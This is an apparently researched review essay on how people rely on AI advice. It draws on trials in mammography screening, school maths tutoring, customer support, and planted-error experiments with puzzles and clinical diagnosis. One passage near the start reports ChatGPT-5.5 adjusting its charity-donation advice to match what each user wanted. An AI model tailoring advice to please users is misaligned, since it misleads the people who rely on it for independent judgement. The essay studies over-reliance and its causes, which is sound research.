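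*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups, at £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

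There is no correct way to split the prize, so this isn't evidence of under-reliance. It shows that people can think highly of a chatbot's advice without acting differently. The conversations suggest that this happened because the chatbot adapted its advice to what each user wanted. When ChatGPT-5.5 answered the question by itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it recommended about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. The benchmark of moving halfway assumes that the adviser's opinion is independent. Users can learn less from a chatbot that adjusts its advice to them, so they have less reason to move towards its recommendation.

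### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial of AI in breast cancer screening gives this view some of its best support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard Swedish procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

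Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. Radiologists could see the score throughout. On scans scoring 8 or more, they looked first without the AI's marks, then with its marks on suspicious areas.

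This is close to the cost-benefit rule applied by an institution. In the highest-risk group, two radiologists found one cancer for every 14 scans. In the group scoring 1 to 7, which held about three-quarters of all scans, a single radiologist found one for every 5,000 or so. A second reading of all those low-risk scans would have taken a lot of time and probably found few more cancers. The programme cut the number of readings by 44% by relying on the AI to decide which scans should get a second one.

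The radiologists also used their own judgment. Their instructions were to call a woman back for further tests if the AI placed her in the top 1% of risk, unless the alarm was obviously false. They called back 189 of the 490 women in that group, and 136 of the 189 had cancer.

Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to use the AI's influence on radiologists, expecting that high scores would make them more alert and low scores would prevent needless alarms. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. But false alarms reveal only commission errors. If low scores made radiologists careless, they would miss cancers, many of which would be found between screening rounds. The final results, which count these cancers, are therefore the better test. They occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without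 it. The difference could be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more of these cancers with AI, but they rule out a large rise in missed cancers.

The trial still can't show how often radiologists over-relied on the AI. Nobody recorded what each radiologist would have decided without it, so nobody can count the correct judgements it overturned. The trial also can't separate the effects of the score, the marks and the choice of which scans got two readers. Kristina Lång, who led the team, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers were now running the same AI on the control group's scans, to compare how radiologists read low-risk and high-risk scans with and without it. Sánchez points out that the trial also did not measure deaths or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Almost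 all the radiologists were experienced. Lång and colleagues warned that reliance could become harmful over time if people come to regard the system as safe.

### How people and AI perform together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks measured in different ways, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but somewhat worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

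The average combines two opposite results. The combination did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (−0.54), but it beat both when the person was better (0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify images of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81%, and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

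The hotel result supports the view that people should rely more on the assistant. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 73%, four points more than people actually did, so people must have rejected good advice more often than they usefully rejected bad advice. In the bird task, however, accepting every suggestion would have lowered people's score from 81% to 73%.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a successor by the same three researchers that AI agents update as new studies appear. It covers only generative AI and included 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled separate parts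 of a task, though this is a correlation across very different studies.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is one exception to the average. People alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which they couldn't have done by copying its answers.

### Whether users know enough to apply the rule

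The main objection to this view is that most users don't know the quantities in the rule. A chatbot's error rate varies with the subject and the wording of the question, and may change whenever the company updates the model. If the employee in the example believes the rate is 1% when it is 5%, they will skip one-minute checks worth 1.8 minutes each. The loss from an error can be just as hard to judge. Someone without medical knowledge may not realise that a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together could be fatal, and so may not think to check it. People also have trouble combining advice with what they do know. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites a 2026 finding that people with private information weigh AI advice naively.

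Even the maze experiments partly support the objection. Before the main task, participants practised with the AI and learned at once whether each answer was right. Those in the easy and medium conditions saw it fail on two of ten practice mazes, the same rate as in the main task. Vasconcelos and colleagues added this training because people in pilot tests behaved erratically until they were familiar with the AI. The participants who weighed pros and cons had therefore already seen a fair sample of the AI's mistakes, and chatbot users seldom see such a sample.

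Defenders can reply that feedback teaches people what they need to know, and that most experiments withhold it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten included a condition with such feedback. Without feedback, people working with AI tended to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.17), while with feedback they tended to do better (*g* = 0.12). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so the gap may reflect other differences between the studies. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the poor average shows a fixed human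 weakness.

Feedback works best when it is quick and accurate. A programmer learns within seconds that code crashes, but may never learn that it has a security hole. A radiologist may wait two years to learn that a scan contained a cancer. People can make their own feedback by checking a few answers at random, including ones they would skip under the rule, since a user who never checks can't notice that the error rate has changed. But this is slow when errors are rare. If checks catch 60% of errors, a user needs to make about 100 without finding a mistake to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 5%. At one check for every twenty answers, that would take 2,000 answers.

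Organisations can learn much faster, because they can pool many people's cases and track the outcomes. The Swedish researchers matched their screening results against a regional cancer registry. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy agreement has no similar record to check the answer against.

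## The view that the kind of help decides the effect

The rule for when to check an AI's answer counts only the errors a check would catch. It leaves out what people learn by doing the work, which matters more to a trainee than to an employee with a report to finish. On a third view, the same AI assistant can make one person worse at reasoning and another better, depending on whether it gives answers or guidance, whether the person tries the problem first, and what the person wants to learn. A language student who has a chatbot translate their homework misses the practice, but a tourist who only wants to read a menu loses nothing by having it translated.

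### Why difficulty can help

Some kinds of practice slow people down but improve what they can do later. The psychologist Robert Bjork called the obstacles in such practice "desirable difficulties". Students who try to recall a chapter with the book closed, for example, usually find this harder than rereading it, but they tend to remember more of it weeks later. How well people perform during practice is therefore a poor guide to how much they are learning.

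A difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. A pupil who doesn't know what a slope is will gain little from half an hour stuck on a question about parallel lines. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) explains that too little help leaves students stuck, while too much replaces the thinking they would have learned from. Education researchers call this trade-off the assistance dilemma.

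Good mentors change how much they help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe a mentor whose student keeps coming back for solutions to coding problems. Eventually the mentor stops giving solutions and talks to the student about practice. By contrast, current AI assistants rarely refuse to help, however often someone asks.

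Under this theory, an answer should harm learning when it replaces the student's own work. Chen and colleagues note that students may still learn from a proof step written by an AI if they explain why it follows and use it to continue the proof.

### The school mathematics trial

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked on practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their textbook and notes, or with one of two GPT-4 chatbots.

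An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* prints the instructions that each chatbot received for one practice problem, which asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot, GPT Base, received the problem and a short instruction to tutor the pupil and carefully follow the pupil's requests. If a pupil asked for the answer, it usually gave a full solution.

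The guided chatbot, GPT Tutor, also received the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. Its instructions were to ask pupils what they had tried, then begin with small hints, and never to give the full solution. A pupil who had made no progress would get a question about the slopes of parallel lines.

The table shows average scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the textbook group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

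| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with the textbook alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, or about five points out of 100. Despite its much higher practice scores, the GPT Tutor group did about as well on the exam as the textbook group, give or take two or three points. Because both chatbots used the same model, the trial is good evidence that the effect of AI help can vary.

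The pupils' messages suggest why the two groups differed. Those with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Those with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they learned to ask for help and offer their own attempts.

But the chatbots also differed in accuracy. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers, while GPT Tutor had the solutions in its instructions. GPT Base might therefore have harmed learning by teaching wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues found that its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. Simple arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, though pupils should have caught them more easily. Both findings suggest that pupils were copying answers without following the working.

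This doesn't fully settle the question. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT Base always got right was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. A cleaner trial would give both chatbots the solutions and vary only whether they reveal them. Liu and colleagues came closer with GPT-5, which had the correct solutions. People who used it mainly for answers later did worse on their own than those who used it for hints, but participants chose how to use it.

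Pupils also misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam. Pupils would therefore have struggled to judge whether a shortcut was worth the lost practice. The exam came straight after practice, though, so the trial measured how much pupils learned in a lesson and did not show that they lost skills they already had.

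A later trial in UK classrooms suggests that guided AI can improve students' learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, with human tutors supervising its messages. After help from LearnLM, students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The estimated probability that LearnLM was truly better was about 94%.

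### What support workers kept during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer-support workers solved per hour by 15% on average, and by more among new and less skilled workers. They studied 5,172 workers at a large American software company while it was introducing the assistant, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used a GPT model that its makers had trained further on the company's past chats, including those of its best workers. It suggested replies during live chats and linked to technical documents, and workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

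The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes or hours, and these outages give a rough measure of how workers performed without it. Workers who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster during an outage than they had been before they got it. After three months of use, they were faster even without its suggestions.

Copying alone would not explain why workers with more exposure to the assistant were faster during outages. But the estimates are noisy, and outages did not happen at random. When the assistant was down, chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before it was introduced, but when it was running, they were only 10% to 15% shorter. Learning can't explain why workers would be faster without the assistant than with it, so the chats during outages probably differed from the others. The researchers also had only the length of these chats, and could not tell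 whether the workers had solved the customers' problems.

Workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month became faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not improve, even after long access. This is evidence against the simplest version of the third view, in which taking ready-made answers stops people from learning. But workers chose how closely to follow the assistant, so those who followed it closely may have been more eager to learn. Another explanation, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that workers who ignore a suggestion never find out how the customer would have reacted to it.

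### Why the two results might differ

A support worker who accepts a suggestion still has to decide whether it fits the customer's case, and then deal with the reply. If the worker asks more questions before diagnosing a fault, or pauses to sum up the problem, the customer's reaction soon shows whether this helps. A pupil who copies an equation from a chatbot gets no such feedback on their own understanding.

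Customer support also includes skills that people can copy from good examples, since a sentence that calms one angry customer may work on the next with little change. A pupil who copies the answer 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 still needs the method that produced it to solve the next problem.

The workers also kept practising without help. When the assistant was running normally, it gave no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and workers followed only about 38% of the suggestions they got. Pupils with GPT Base, by contrast, could ask for the answer to every practice problem.

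These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them. Tsipursky makes this point about the role of feedback in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026). The studies also differed in how long people used the AI, how good its advice was and how the researchers measured performance without it. Anyone can explain a result afterwards by pointing to the kind of help people received, so testing the third view requires experiments that change one feature at a time.

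Customers' reactions may also be poor feedback. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some customer-service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Those workers finished chats faster and got better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other workers' customers to return with the same problem within three days. A worker who learns from customers' reactions may therefore get better at pleasing them without getting better at solving their problems. The highest-rated workers got lower ratings and more repeat contacts when they had the assistant.

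Not every school or university study finds that open access to AI harms learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised trial, students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. Some of this advantage had faded a week later. Students with AI broke the test rules more often, but most of the effect remained after adjusting for this. They had mostly used AI to explain difficult ideas or summarise readings, and only 16% had used it to draft answers. Under the third view, we would expect a gain from this kind of use, but the students chose it rather than being assigned to it.

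### Whether people would choose guidance

One objection is that people with a deadline will take the quick answer even when a guided mode is available, because learning takes effort now for a benefit that comes later, if at all. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) observed high-school students using AI as a tutor, a collaborator or a solver. They worked through the material most actively with the tutor, but also showed the most signs of strain.

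People may like a guided tool and still not use it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students gave an interactive AI example good usability ratings, but few chose it when they could pick their own materials. An ordinary worked example offered a complete solution. The study suggests that students weighed effort against usefulness for the task, although it did not measure this. A deadline would presumably make the complete solution even more attractive.

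People can also get answers out of a guided chatbot by insisting. In the university course that Chen and colleagues studied, a GPT-4o chatbot had instructions to give hints and avoid complete proof steps. One student ignored its guiding questions and twice told it to give the answer, and each time it supplied more of the solution. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning as using questions, hints and gradual explanations. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that in informal tests, Study Mode still gave away answers with little prompting.

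Defenders of the third view can reply that users don't make this choice alone, because schools, employers and software companies decide which option is easiest. The Turkish trial supports both sides. Pupils using GPT Tutor could not switch to a plain chatbot, because staff watched to make sure nobody opened another website or program. Guidance prevented the loss when it was the only AI help available, but the trial doesn't show how many pupils would have chosen it.

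Less strict measures can also change how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) ran an experiment that varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked less often when help cost more. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves also improved more, though this is a correlation. Designers can also require users to make an attempt before they get feedback, as another tool in Chen and colleagues' course did.

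Teachers can also show students how to ask for guidance. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) compared four ways of doing this in an introductory programming course, from a reminder that took less than a minute to an exercise of more than half an hour. Students who chose the parts of a good prompt from a list showed 88% of the immediate improvement that the longest exercise produced, in under a third of the time. The study measured how students wrote prompts, and they might still ask for the answer the night before an assignment is due.

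Workplaces can set aside time for unaided practice. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to rely less on autopilot so that they would keep the skills to take over when it fails. Many employers have less reason to do this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, so if a company accepted slower work to build their skills, they would often take those skills to another employer.

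## How often people follow wrong AI advice

The three views differ first on what people do when an AI assistant is wrong. If assistants replace people's own reasoning, people should adopt wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. If reliance is mostly sensible, people should reject more wrong advice when they have a reason to check it and know enough to judge it. The third view is mainly about learning and predicts less about how people respond to a single wrong answer.

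Researchers usually test how often people follow wrong AI advice by planting errors in it, so that they know which answers are wrong. People in these experiments usually follow more than half of the wrong advice, but the number of questions they answer correctly falls by far less than that suggests.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran their first experiment in a university laboratory with 359 people, who each answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question. It added a short explanation to every answer.

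People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they opened the chat, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They rejected wrong advice nearly three times as often as correct advice (20.2% vs. 7.3%), so at least some of them were judging the answers.

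The 79.8% figure covers only the questions on which participants opened the chat. They opened it on 52.8% of the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Out of 100 such questions, participants followed the chatbot's answer on 42, rejected it on 11 and never consulted the chatbot on 47.

People would probably have gotten about two-thirds of those 42 answers wrong without the chatbot. People working alone got about 46 questions in 100 right, and people whose chatbot gave wrong answers got about 32 right, so the bad advice added roughly 14 errors per 100 questions.

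Another rate is closer to the RSR measure, which counts only cases where the person already had the right answer. If the people who opened the chat would have done as well alone as the group without AI, they would have got about 24 of those 53 questions right. They lost about 14 of those 24 right answers, or roughly 60%. This estimate is rough because people who chose to open the chat may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

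| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 80% | Wrong answers that people followed, out of those they saw |
| About 60% | Right answers that people lost, out of those they would have given alone on questions where they opened the chat |
| 42% | Questions on which people followed the chatbot, out of all those where it was wrong |
| 14 points | The fall in accuracy, compared with having no chatbot |

Shaw and Nave also pooled their three experiments and found that, after adjusting for differences between people and questions, the odds of a correct answer were 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. In the first experiment, the percentage of correct answers, as opposed to the odds, was a little over twice as high (71.0% against 31.5%).

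The same results can support the view that reliance is sensible. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, so even a chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, access to the chatbot would make them less accurate only if it was wrong on more than about 64% of the questions.

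### What pay and feedback changed

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of the 450 people recruited online got feedback after each question, and earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. The other 212 got neither pay nor feedback. Everyone answered one of the seven questions without the chatbot.

Without pay or feedback, people rejected 20.0% of wrong advice and 12.4% of right advice, so they barely told the two apart. With pay and feedback, they rejected 42.3% of wrong advice and 7.8% of right advice. The table shows how accuracy changed.

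| | Neither | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with pay and feedback did better in every row, but their accuracy still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right (81.0%) or wrong (45.5%). Compared with answering alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points and the other group's by about 12. As a share of each group's unaided accuracy, the loss was almost identical, at 29% and 28%.

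Pay and feedback therefore made people much better at the puzzles, and people who know the answer reject more wrong advice. The accuracy figures provide no evidence that motivated people were better at keeping an answer they would have found alone. But the top row is based on one question per person and could be off by several points, so motivated people may still have been somewhat better at this.

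### Trust and ability

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following the chatbot when it was wrong, and was also more likely to open the chat. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so copying the chatbot's answers may have raised the trust they reported.

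Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a two-minute test of 13 questions. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher had less than a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice. A person who can solve the puzzle can see that the chatbot's answer is wrong, so this difference may have little to do with attitudes to AI.

People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong, mainly because they consulted it less. When they did open the chat, they followed its wrong answers about as often as other people. In the second experiment, trust again predicted who followed the chatbot, but fluid intelligence did not. That analysis combined right and wrong advice. Participants with higher fluid intelligence may follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and the two effects would cancel out.

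### Radiologists and physicians

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professionals resist bad advice when they work in their own field rather than on unfamiliar puzzles. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a fair reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

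| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's advice was good, so a hospital that checked its radiologists' work mostly on those cases could easily miss the difference in skill that appeared when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a scan as more suspicious than it was, a mistake that could send healthy women for further tests.

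Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare these ratings with ratings made without AI. The study therefore has equivalents of the puzzle experiment's 71.0% and 31.5%, but not of the 45.8% that people scored without AI. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the size of each effect is unknown.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, held between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o and any conventional resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors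 into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the errors were meant to be subtle, but a trained doctor should be able to identify them.

Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given flawed recommendations in half their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group's averages include the cases with sound advice, so the loss on the flawed ones was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so some doctors never saw the advice, as in the puzzle experiment.

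The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled by a chatbot, but Sánchez points out that it can't show whether the training helped. Every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI.

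Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Ganapini and colleagues, who think cognitive surrender is just ordinary deference to a source, predicted this kind of result. It suggests that people in these medical studies followed wrong AI advice partly because they find it hard to reject any confident second opinion.

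All of these experiments count commission errors, but omission errors may be just as serious. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of scans with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its researchers chose the scans to include many AI errors.

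### How much experience protects people

Inexperienced radiologists were about 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong AI advice than with right advice, and very experienced ones about 37 points less accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of whether experience also helps outside radiology. In the study, 259 Swedish medical students and primary-care doctors viewed 21 photographs of children's eardrums and had 30 seconds to decide whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the same images in a new order, with made-up AI probabilities for each diagnosis. These favoured the right diagnosis on 18 images and a wrong one on three.

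Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three images where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. This drop of about 16 points is close to the 14-point drop in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

Everyone judged each image twice, so the results also show how individual answers changed. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, they dropped the right answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). Part of this was ordinary inconsistency, since people also dropped 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. The 174 dropped answers are only 3% of all 5,439 judgements. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% rate among pathologists is also a share of all judgements.

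The AI also led people from a wrong answer to a right one 784 times. When people had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 51% of cases. They were about as likely to take harmful advice as helpful advice, and gained overall because the AI was usually right.

Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced participants were misled more often, but their figures support this only in part.

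| Clinical experience | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with wrong AI advice | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

The most experienced doctors finished with the highest accuracy because they started with it. Their accuracy fell by more percentage points than any other group's, though they lost a smaller share of their right answers than the students did. Each row is based on only three images, and the most experienced group had just 34 people, so small differences between the rows mean little. Hedman and colleagues also claim that the most experienced physicians were not misled, but the table doesn't support this.

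A smaller study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger difference. Using real medical records, 21 clinicians decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. For two of each clinician's four cases, an AI tool underlined relevant behaviours in the text and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time. When it was right, trainees did better than trained clinicians (68.75% against 56.25%).

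Leroy and colleagues read this as a sign that experienced clinicians can become too sceptical of good advice. That may be true, but the 0% is based on only four decisions and the 66.7% on six. If two trainees had decided differently, their figure would have been 50%.

In one of the two cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the child's notes saying that the child had autism. The AI suggested that the child did not, and only two of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion made the right decision. Without the AI, three of six got it right, so the other three overlooked or discounted the sentence even though no AI contradicted it.

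Experience seems to help mainly by giving people more knowledge to check advice against. This fits the result for fluid intelligence, and the idea that people judge an AI more accurately when they are good at the task themselves. People who consult an assistant because they don't know the subject would have little such knowledge to draw on.

### Confidence

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, having a chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it, and their average accuracy was about five points higher. People were already overconfident without the chatbot, and it widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 20 points to about 26. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than those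 who got fewer. Unease about wrong answers would reduce the harm, because people could then look for a second source.

In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question. Their ratings averaged 82.2 with the chatbot and 77.5 without it. People were more often right on the questions where they felt more confident, but they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

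The ear study found a milder version of this. On the images where the AI was right, average confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.3 on a six-point scale. On the three images where it was wrong, confidence stayed at 3.2, although accuracy dropped by 16 points. Participants were already less sure about those three images before they saw any advice. They seem to have sensed that the images were hard and followed the AI anyway, which is reasonable for someone who believes the AI is better at hard cases.

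In the autism study, clinicians' confidence was slightly higher when the AI was wrong than when it was right (1.40 against 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Across these studies, people who followed wrong AI advice rarely felt enough doubt to affect their confidence ratings. This fits Shaw and Nave's claim that fluent answers prevent doubt, but it fits equally well with people assuming that the AI was right, as it usually is.

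### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, and the AI in the mammogram study was wrong on 30% of the main set. Sánchez notes that 30% is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The puzzle experiments are even further from ordinary conditions, because chatbots are good at these puzzles. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces results that Hagendorff and colleagues published in 2023 for 150 similar questions. ChatGPT-4 answered 96% correctly, compared with 38% for people, and almost never gave the tempting wrong answer. Shaw and Nave had to instruct their chatbot to give such answers.

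The total harm from wrong advice depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. If a chatbot were right on 96% of the puzzles and people used it as they did in the first experiment, they would score about 69%, compared with 46% alone. Wrong advice would lower their score by less than one right answer per 100 questions.

The frequency of planted errors matters much less for measuring how people respond when an error occurs. Participants in the first experiment got no feedback, so they couldn't easily discover how unreliable the chatbot was. They probably treated it like the chatbots they already knew, so the 80% rate at which they followed its wrong advice may be a fair guide to how people respond when a normally reliable assistant is wrong. When feedback exposed the errors in the third experiment, people rejected twice as many. Frequent planted errors could therefore make experiments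 understate how often people follow rare ones. The ear study is consistent with this. Its AI was right on 86% of the images, a plausible figure for a real product, and people still gave up more than half of their right answers when it was wrong.

A second objection is that nobody in these experiments had much to lose. Participants in the puzzle experiments earned cents, and no patient depended on the radiologists' ratings. Most randomised trials with physicians have used written cases rather than real patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) came closer to practice, although its consultations were still simulated. It tested an assistant that made suggestions by voice while doctors were questioning the patient, and again reports signs of over-reliance.

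Some evidence from real care comes from older technology. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted its wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Over-reliance therefore happens even when patients can be hurt. But the clinicians presumably caught the other three-quarters, a much better record than most participants had in the experiments. They may have been more careful because the patients were real, or the errors may have been easy to spot on the tracing.

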